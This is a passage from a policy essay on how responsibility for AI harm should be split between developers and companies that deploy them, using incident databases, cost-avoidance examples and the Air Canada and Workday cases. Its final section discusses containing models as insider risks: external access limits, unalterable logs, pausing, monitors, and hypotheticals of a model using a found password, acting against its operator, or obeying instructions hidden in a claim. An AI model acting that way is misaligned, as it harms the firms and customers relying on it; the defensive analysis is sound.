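Incident databases offer a different kind of evidence because they start from harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, along with 4,743 related reports, mostly from the media. The database records the developer and the deployer separately. The deployer is whoever is responsible for the system in the real world, which is close to the business sense but also includes individuals such as scammers.

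The developer and the deployer were both known in 71.5% of incidents. They were the same in almost 45% of all incidents, leaving about 27% in which they were known to be different. Neither was known in another 9.4%, and most of those cases involved deepfakes.

The 27% also includes government users. Government bodies were the deployers in 37% of those incidents, and a third of the government cases involved the police. Companies and individuals known to have used someone else's AI therefore account for at most 17% of the database.

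The figures are different for people who never chose to use AI, such as job applicants and shoppers. When they were harmed, the developer was a third party in 25% of cases and could not be identified in another 32%. The insurer's policyholders would belong to this group.

Individual cases show how one company can shift responsibility to another. A tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, and the developer's spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of running AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher said that its supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. By the OECD's reasoning, neither reply is enough, because the developer should answer for the error rate it advertised and the hospital for testing the tool on its own patients,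 and a publisher can check that its listed authors are real people.

Companies rarely explain AI incidents publicly. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports as responses to incidents, but Richards and colleagues found that only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. They found none for the typical case in which a business used a large technology company's language model.

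Other research suggests that much of the harm from AI begins after the model leaves the developer. In *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues (2025) studied 202 privacy and ethics incidents and traced many of them to poor decisions by organisations and failures to follow the law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that policies aimed only at models could miss harm that arises when organisations integrate AI into their work or when human oversight fails. CSET also finds that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capabilities, and that many incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems.

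CSET's finding counts against texts that cover only frontier AI, although those texts are mostly about severe harm that has not happened yet.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate

Corporate users may cause more than 17% of the harm from AI. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the public databases hold only what someone has reported or volunteered, often in news articles. Developers and deployers have fuller records of their own systems, but developers, at least, have little incentive to share what they find.

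Journalists are also more likely to report a Tesla hitting a parked fire engine than a roof insurance claim delayed by three weeks, and the policyholder may not know that software was involved. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), Tesla and Facebook are the most frequent deployers in the database, with about 6% of incidents each. Both mostly use AI that they build themselves, which raises the share of cases where the developer and deployer are the same. For these reasons, the database probably understates the role of companies that use AI, but nobody knows by how much.

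The labels are also a problem. In one case, the database lists hackers who exploited Meta's AI as deployers alongside Meta. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) avoids this by reassigning the roles in 1,901 incidents from several databases, based on the original articles and the EU AI Act's definitions. It then compares the incidents with what the companies involved have disclosed to the US securities regulator, which is a good way to check whether a company warned investors about the kind of harm it later caused.

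*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) started with 1,365 incidents and kept 480, after dropping scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other cases with little bearing on how organisations manage AI in use. This selection could also easily raise the share of corporate users in the sample without any change in their conduct.

What companies do after an AI failure is also hard to measure. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used one media article for each of 9,705 entries from three databases, and classified the responses in 6,893 of them. They had to add four categories, including one for avoidance and denial, to an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk. At least 77% of the classified entries fell into one or more of the new categories. But the responses include those of courts and regulators, and the researchers did not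 check whether anyone carried out what the articles reported.

Calculating a true failure rate would require counting the AI systems in use as well as the failures. The EU may get closer to one once its requirement that companies using high-risk AI report serious incidents takes effect.

### Has any declaration changed what companies do?

No published study appears to show that a declaration changed how corporate users of AI behave, and the indirect evidence gives little reason to think one has. In one study, 13% of companies publicly disclosed which AI framework they follow. These companies most often named the EU AI Act (53%), followed by NIST's risk framework (12%) and the ISO/IEC standards (10%). The OECD's principles, the G7's Hiroshima process and UNESCO's Recommendation were also options, but none made the top three, so at most 10% of this group named each one, or about 1.3% of all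 the companies in the study.

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO conclude that companies are much more likely to follow a framework when the law requires it. That is plausible, but many of these companies are legally required to follow the AI Act, and companies that name a law do not necessarily obey it. A company may also follow the OECD's ideas without knowing it, by complying with a standard or law that borrowed them.

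Trends over time also can't show whether the summits changed what companies do. Thomson Reuters reports that the share of S&P 500 companies making disclosures about AI rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Three summits took place in that period, but the EU also passed the AI Act, investors began asking questions, and many companies started using generative AI and so had something to disclose. The first duties under the AI Act took effect on 2 February 2025, eight days before the Paris summit opened. Someone comparing European companies before and after that month could easily mistake the law's effect for the summit's.

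The employers' pledge from Paris would be a better test. Researchers could match the 70 or so signatories with similar non-signatories in the same countries and industries, and follow both groups for several years. Both would face the same laws, so the AI Act could not explain a difference between them. The employers who signed may already have been improving faster, so researchers would also need data from before the pledge. They should ask unions whether the employer consulted them before introducing a system, rather than rely on the employer's website.

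Random selection would deal with that difficulty. An insurance association with 400 members could pick 200 by lot and help them apply the OECD's six steps. A year later, auditors who don't know which insurers got help would count those that have compared their error rates between groups of customers. If 24% of the helped insurers have done so and 12% of the others, the help almost certainly worked, because the true difference is probably between 5 and 19 percentage points. If the figures are 16% and 12%, the difference could be due to chance, and the study would need many more insurers.

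Such an experiment would measure the effect of practical help with the OECD's guidance. Nobody can run the same experiment on the Bletchley Declaration, because governments published it to every company at once.

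## How should responsibility be divided between developers and users?

Developers and the companies that use their models should share responsibility, because each can prevent harm that the other cannot. Each task should go to the company that can do it best. The company that decides someone's claim or job application should answer to that person first, and be able to recover money from its supplier later.

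### Five grounds for responsibility

People usually hold a company responsible for harm because it caused the harm, knew about the danger, could control it, profited from it or can afford to pay. All five grounds apply to both developers and corporate users, but to different degrees.

A developer knows how it trained a model, which tests the model failed and what other customers have complained about. An insurer that uses the model knows its own policyholders, its claims and the permissions it has given the system, such as rejecting claims without asking an adjuster. Much of the developer's knowledge never reaches the insurer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three possible reasons: a supplier may keep what it knows confidential, may not realise that it has created a risk, or may supply technology that becomes risky only in combination with another company's.

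Not knowing about a problem is a poor excuse, though, if a company could easily have found it. The insurer that tested its system on 1,000 valid claims needed nothing from the developer to learn that the model rejected second-language customers more often, so an insurer that never ran such a test can't say it had no way of knowing.

Control is divided too, since the developer can repair the model but the insurer decides how to use it. The developer can also refuse to sell the model for certain uses, though it loses most of its control once it publishes the weights.

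The developer and the user both profit, and the user may well profit more. If the developer earns 10 cents on each of the insurer's 60,000 claims a year, it receives €6,000. If the system saves an adjuster ten minutes per claim, the insurer saves 10,000 hours of work. It would be odd for the insurer to keep those savings while the developer paid for every mistake. But the developer may also earn 10 cents a claim from thousands of other customers.

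One company is rarely the only cause of a harm. The insurer's second-language customers were denied payment because of both its instruction to reject vague accounts and the model's tendency to misread short ones. If either factor had been absent, the insurer would have paid most of them. The OECD's distinction between causing harm and contributing to it allows for shared responsibility.

The developer is often better able to compensate people, because it may be one of the richest companies in the world while its customer is a dental clinic. But a large bank that buys a screening tool from a start-up with six employees is better able to pay than the start-up.

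Knowledge and control matter most in deciding who should prevent harm, because a company can't fix a problem it can't see or change. Profit and ability to pay matter little for prevention but are important in deciding who should compensate victims. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* favours dividing responsibility by each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, so that suppliers that helped create a risk share responsibility with the user.

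### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Economists who study law would use a simpler rule, giving the duty to prevent a harm to whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". Society would then get the same safety for less money.

Suppose 200 companies use the same model, and a flaw in it affects all of them. The developer can fix the flaw once for $2 million. If it doesn't, each company has to check for the flaw separately at a cost of $50,000, or $10 million in all. The developer should therefore fix it, which saves $8 million. It could recover the full cost by charging each customer an extra $10,000, and each customer would still save $40,000.

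One of the 200 companies, a retailer, has also given its chatbot the wrong refund rule. The chatbot tells shoppers they have 60 days to return sale items, but the shop doesn't take sale items back. The retailer should correct the rule, which it can do for $5,000. The developer cannot see the mistake, because a 60-day refund is a normal policy for a shop. To find it, the developer would have to collect each company's refund policy and compare it with what that company's chatbot tells people.

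If the developer had fewer than 40 customers, their separate checks would cost less than $2 million in total, making them cheaper than the developer's repair. Popular models have far more customers than that, so by this argument the developer is usually responsible for flaws in the model itself. This may not hold for a vendor that builds a specialised system for five hospitals.

The rule can also be harsh. If the flaw does only $1.6 million of harm in total, a $2 million repair costs more than it saves, so under the rule, the flaw should be left alone. That may be reasonable if the flaw delays parcels, but it is much less reasonable if the flaw makes the model reject job applicants from one ethnic group, because people have a claim not to suffer discrimination even when preventing it is expensive. A court applying the rule also needs to know what a repair would cost, which the developer knows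 best and has a reason to exaggerate.

### What happens if one side pays for everything

If either developers or users had to pay for all the harm, the other group would have less reason to be careful.

In a hypothetical example with the same 200 companies, the flaw in the model does $30,000 of harm to each company's customers before a newer model replaces it, for a total of $6 million. Twenty of the companies also have a wrong refund rule, and each wrong rule costs shoppers $40,000. For simplicity, the companies consider only what they must spend on prevention or compensation, not their reputations.

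If the users pay for all the harm, each will choose to pay $30,000 in compensation rather than $50,000 for a check. The developer pays nothing, so it doesn't fix the flaw, even though a repair would cost a third of the harm. If all 200 users contributed $10,000 towards the repair, each would save $20,000, but they would first have to find one another, and each would prefer the others to pay. The 20 companies with wrong refund rules do correct them, because a correction costs $5,000, less than the $40,000 they would otherwise pay.

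If the developer pays for everything, it fixes the model. But the 20 companies then have no financial reason to correct their refund rules, and the developer pays $800,000 for mistakes it couldn't see. It would probably charge each of its 200 customers another $4,000 to cover this, so the 180 careful companies would help pay for the mistakes of the 20 careless ones.

| Who pays for the harm | The flaw in the model | The 20 wrong refund rules | Total cost |
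|---|---|---|---|
| Users pay for everything | Nobody fixes it: $6 million of harm | Users correct them: $100,000 | $6.1 million |
| The developer pays for everything | The developer fixes it: $2 million | Nobody corrects them: $800,000 of harm | $2.8 million |
| Each pays for the harm it can prevent more cheaply | The developer fixes it: $2 million | Users correct them: $100,000 | $2.1 million |

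With these figures, putting all the responsibility on the developer is better than putting it all on the users, but only because wrong refund rules are fairly rare. If 115 or more of the 200 companies had one, putting it all on the users would be better. Dividing the responsibility is cheapest in both cases.

A court could come close to this division by making each company pay for the harm it could have prevented at reasonable cost. The shopper shouldn't have to wait for the court to decide. The retailer can honour the refund now and argue with the developer afterwards.

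### Can users do what this asks of them?

Companies that use AI can't test for some flaws in a model they can't inspect. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that even companies that modify a model may know too little about it to identify or reduce the risks. But a company without access can still notice the results of a flaw, even if it may be unable to explain them. The insurer found its problem by comparing decisions, without looking inside the model. If a company can't test for a serious danger, it can decide not to use the model for that task.

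A stronger objection is that developers can use contracts to shift risk onto their customers. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, observe that AI service providers use standard-form contracts, at least for smaller clients, and try to keep control while minimising their own legal risk. A customer typically depends on a big provider far more than the provider depends on any one customer. Either party can promise in the contract to cover the other's losses (an indemnity), as Williams and colleagues note, but a dental clinic is unlikely to get that promise from its provider.

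Such a clause can make the clinic pay for a flaw that only the developer could have fixed, which removes much of the developer's reason to fix it. Legislators could reasonably refuse to enforce these clauses against small customers. At a minimum, the clause should not affect the clinic's patients, who never agreed to it.

Another danger is that blame falls on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the technology. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, because the person shields the technology from blame as a car's crumple zone shields the driver in a crash. For example, the insurer might tell its adjusters to review all 10,800 of the model's rejections each year, but give them two minutes per file instead of 20. This would save 3,240 hours, and whenever an adjuster missed a valid claim, the insurer could say that a human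 had made the final decision. The fault would lie with the managers who set the two-minute limit. A developer can do something similar to a customer by requiring "human review" in its terms of use and then blaming the clinic for every error that the reviewers miss.

### When many companies are involved

When many companies help develop and use an AI system, perhaps none of them is answerable for it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum listed it among four barriers to accountability for computer systems. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits all four barriers and finds that machine learning presents new challenges.

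Cobbe and colleagues argue that the way companies now build software has made the problem harder. Vendors used to combine components into one product and sell it. Now companies often rent services from one another, and each keeps control of its own. A university that buys software to supervise online exams may be using Amazon's facial recognition, repackaged by another company. If the facial recognition works badly for some groups of students, so will the exam software, and the university may struggle to find out why. The same cloud provider may appear at several points in one chain of services, the chain can change from one use to the next, and typically no single company controls all of it.

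Responsibility can still be divided among the companies involved. Cobbe and colleagues describe how the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held, in data protection law, that several companies can be responsible for one chain of data processing, but that each is typically responsible only for the parts it influences. On the same principle, Amazon would be responsible for how well its facial recognition works, the vendor for building it into exam software, and the university for using the result to accuse a student of cheating.

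This is fair to the companies, but the student might have to work out which of three organisations made the mistake. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, the many-hands problem has already led to arguments for strict liability, under which a company pays even if it wasn't careless, or enterprise liability, under which companies in a common enterprise share the liability. Either could reduce how much the student has to investigate. Letting the student claim against the university first would also help, since the university at least knows who its supplier is.

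Regulators would also need to know which companies depend on which others. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence on these dependencies as relatively underdeveloped.

### Companies that alter a model

A downstream modifier has more control over a model than an ordinary user, and therefore more responsibility. It can also undo a developer's safety work without meaning to. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened models' safety training. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on old claim files could do the same by accident. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training, and some modifications make a model much more capable.

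Governments could directly regulate anyone who modifies an AI model, which would let an authority stop a dangerous modification. But there are thousands of modifiers, from individuals to multinationals, and the smallest would find it hardest to comply. Governments could instead make the original developers responsible for limiting what others do to their models. That keeps the number of regulated companies small, but no developer can predict every modification, and one that has published its weights can't prevent many of them. A nervous developer might also forbid useful modifications. A third option is to pass no new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and liability law, but liability only arises after harm, and a victim may be unable to prove who was careless.

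Williams and colleagues would initially focus mainly on the original developers. They recommend voluntary guidance for both these developers and those who modify their models, and want any rules for the original developers to cover the risks from later modifications. They also recommend that governments monitor whether modified models cause harm. Verifiable cases of such harm are surprisingly scarce, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification was the cause, so this caution seems right.

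One possible set of rules would also cover a minority of the companies that modify AI models. They would apply to a company only if it altered an already regulated model and either knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or had other reasons to think the result could be unacceptably risky. The company would have to register and show that it had kept the risk acceptable.

The insurer's fine-tuning would almost certainly fall outside these rules, which are about dangerous models, not late insurance payments. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, however, a company can take on a provider's duties by giving a system a high-risk purpose, even if it doesn't alter the model. The two tests address different problems, so a legislature could sensibly use both.

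Williams and colleagues exclude companies that use a model as it is, but the distinction between using a model and modifying it is unclear. They count software built around a model as a modification, and their examples include changing the prompt. Nearly every company with a chatbot has given it some instructions, so on a literal reading the retailer with the wrong refund rule is a modifier. The ambiguity matters less than it might because their proposed duties depend on how much risk a modification adds.

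### An airline's chatbot and a hiring platform

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied in time, but Air Canada refused. A page the chatbot had linked to ruled out applications after travel.

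In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

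The Air Canada case is much like the example of the retailer's wrong refund rule. Air Canada knew its own policy and was well placed to notice that the chatbot contradicted it. When Moffatt sent a screenshot, an employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

The decision is less useful on how to divide responsibility between companies. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the tribunal did not consider whether a supplier shared the blame. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but did not provide a copy, so a better-prepared company might have had more success. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a legal mailing list, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial, though he expected many similar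 cases.

The other case is against a supplier, the American company Workday. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its recruitment software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday replied that federal discrimination laws didn't cover it because it was only a software vendor.

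In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley argue that Workday's hiring software had put certain groups at a disadvantage. Federal anti-discrimination laws cover an employer's "agent", and she held that a vendor can be one if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, even when software does the rejecting. By contrast, if an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

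At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what the tool was doing to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor weren't liable either, it seemed nobody would be, which is the problem of many hands with only two companies involved. Lin's solution does not excuse employers, who in her words "cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating" functions such as hiring.

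In June 2026 the judge applied similar reasoning to California's own discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. Under that law, a supplier like Workday is directly liable for its own part in any discrimination.

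It may be hard to establish what that part was. A month earlier, another judge had ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests confidential, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge also found that the applicants had not shown that Workday controlled its customers' applicant data. Yet some of the third parties the applicants had asked for data told them to get it from Workday. The lawyers advise companies that use AI in hiring to run their bias tests under legal counsel. This is sensible for a possible defendant, but if vendors do it too, employers may find it harder to learn what those vendors know.

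The court has not yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says it made none of the decisions in question and that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features. It also says applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of these features and the nearly 500 that hadn't. This last point is weaker than it sounds because many job applications end in rejection or silence, so the useful comparison is how often they do in each group. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

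The evidence could support a different division of responsibility for each feature. If employers' settings cause a disparity, each employer can correct its own settings, as the retailer can correct its refund rule. If the cause is common to all customers, Workday, which says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, can fix it once for everyone.

The reasoning in both disputes would probably extend to what the industry now calls AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves, such as choosing a flight and paying for it, although neither dispute involved one. It would be strange if Air Canada were responsible for a chatbot that described a refund but not for an agent that issued it. Lin's test depends on which function an employer has handed over, not on how the software performs it.

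### What can a user do about severe risks?

Severe risks, such as biological weapons or a loss of human control, depend mostly on developers. But ministers recognised in Seoul that these risks also depend on the system around the model. A bank, for example, decides which payment systems and customer records its model can access.

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella (2026) places some of the responsibility on companies that use AI. He proposes that they treat AI models as insider risks, much as they treat powerful people inside the business. He reasons that any capable actor with access to important systems, even one that isn't malicious, can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, and that a company should plan for both. He adds that a supplier's assurances do not relieve a company of responsibility for what AI does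 on its behalf.

In his view, the controls on a model's access and actions must be outside the model, so that it can't change them. The insurer could let its claims system read claim files but not staff emails, and pay up to €2,000 but not change a customer's bank details. These limits would contain an ordinary error, and some of the damage if an attacker hid instructions in a claim or the model began to act against the insurer's wishes. Only the insurer knows what access its claims work needs, so it can usually set these limits more cheaply than the developer.

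Oversight requires a record of the model's actions that the model cannot alter, and someone to read that record. Nadella also wants an authorised person to be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. Companies can use a second model to check the first, but he warns that this may leave one opaque model monitoring another. A clinic with ten employees can't build such controls itself, but it can choose a product that includes them. If the product only books appointments, the clinic can also avoid giving it access to every patient record.

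Reporting incidents matters because one company may see too little to recognise a serious problem. Suppose the insurer's system tries to use a password it found in a customer's file. The insurer blocks the attempt and might not look into it further. But if 30 companies report something similar in the same month, the developer has good reason to investigate the model. Nadella calls for companies to tell the people affected promptly and to share which controls failed. Many companies will be reluctant because a report can lead to embarrassment or a lawsuit. A confidential channel or a legal duty would probably work better than an appeal to good will.

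Nadella has an interest in this argument because Microsoft sells AI, and a supplier benefits when its customers accept responsibility for containing the product. He does demand one thing that only developers can provide, customer access to a model's reasoning, though he concedes that this reasoning isn't dependable enough by itself. The comparison with insiders is also limited, because a developer has far more influence over how its model behaves than a university has over its graduates. A firm that hires a dishonest accountant can't usually blame the accountant's university, but a developer stays responsible for its model even if the customer should have watched it more closely.
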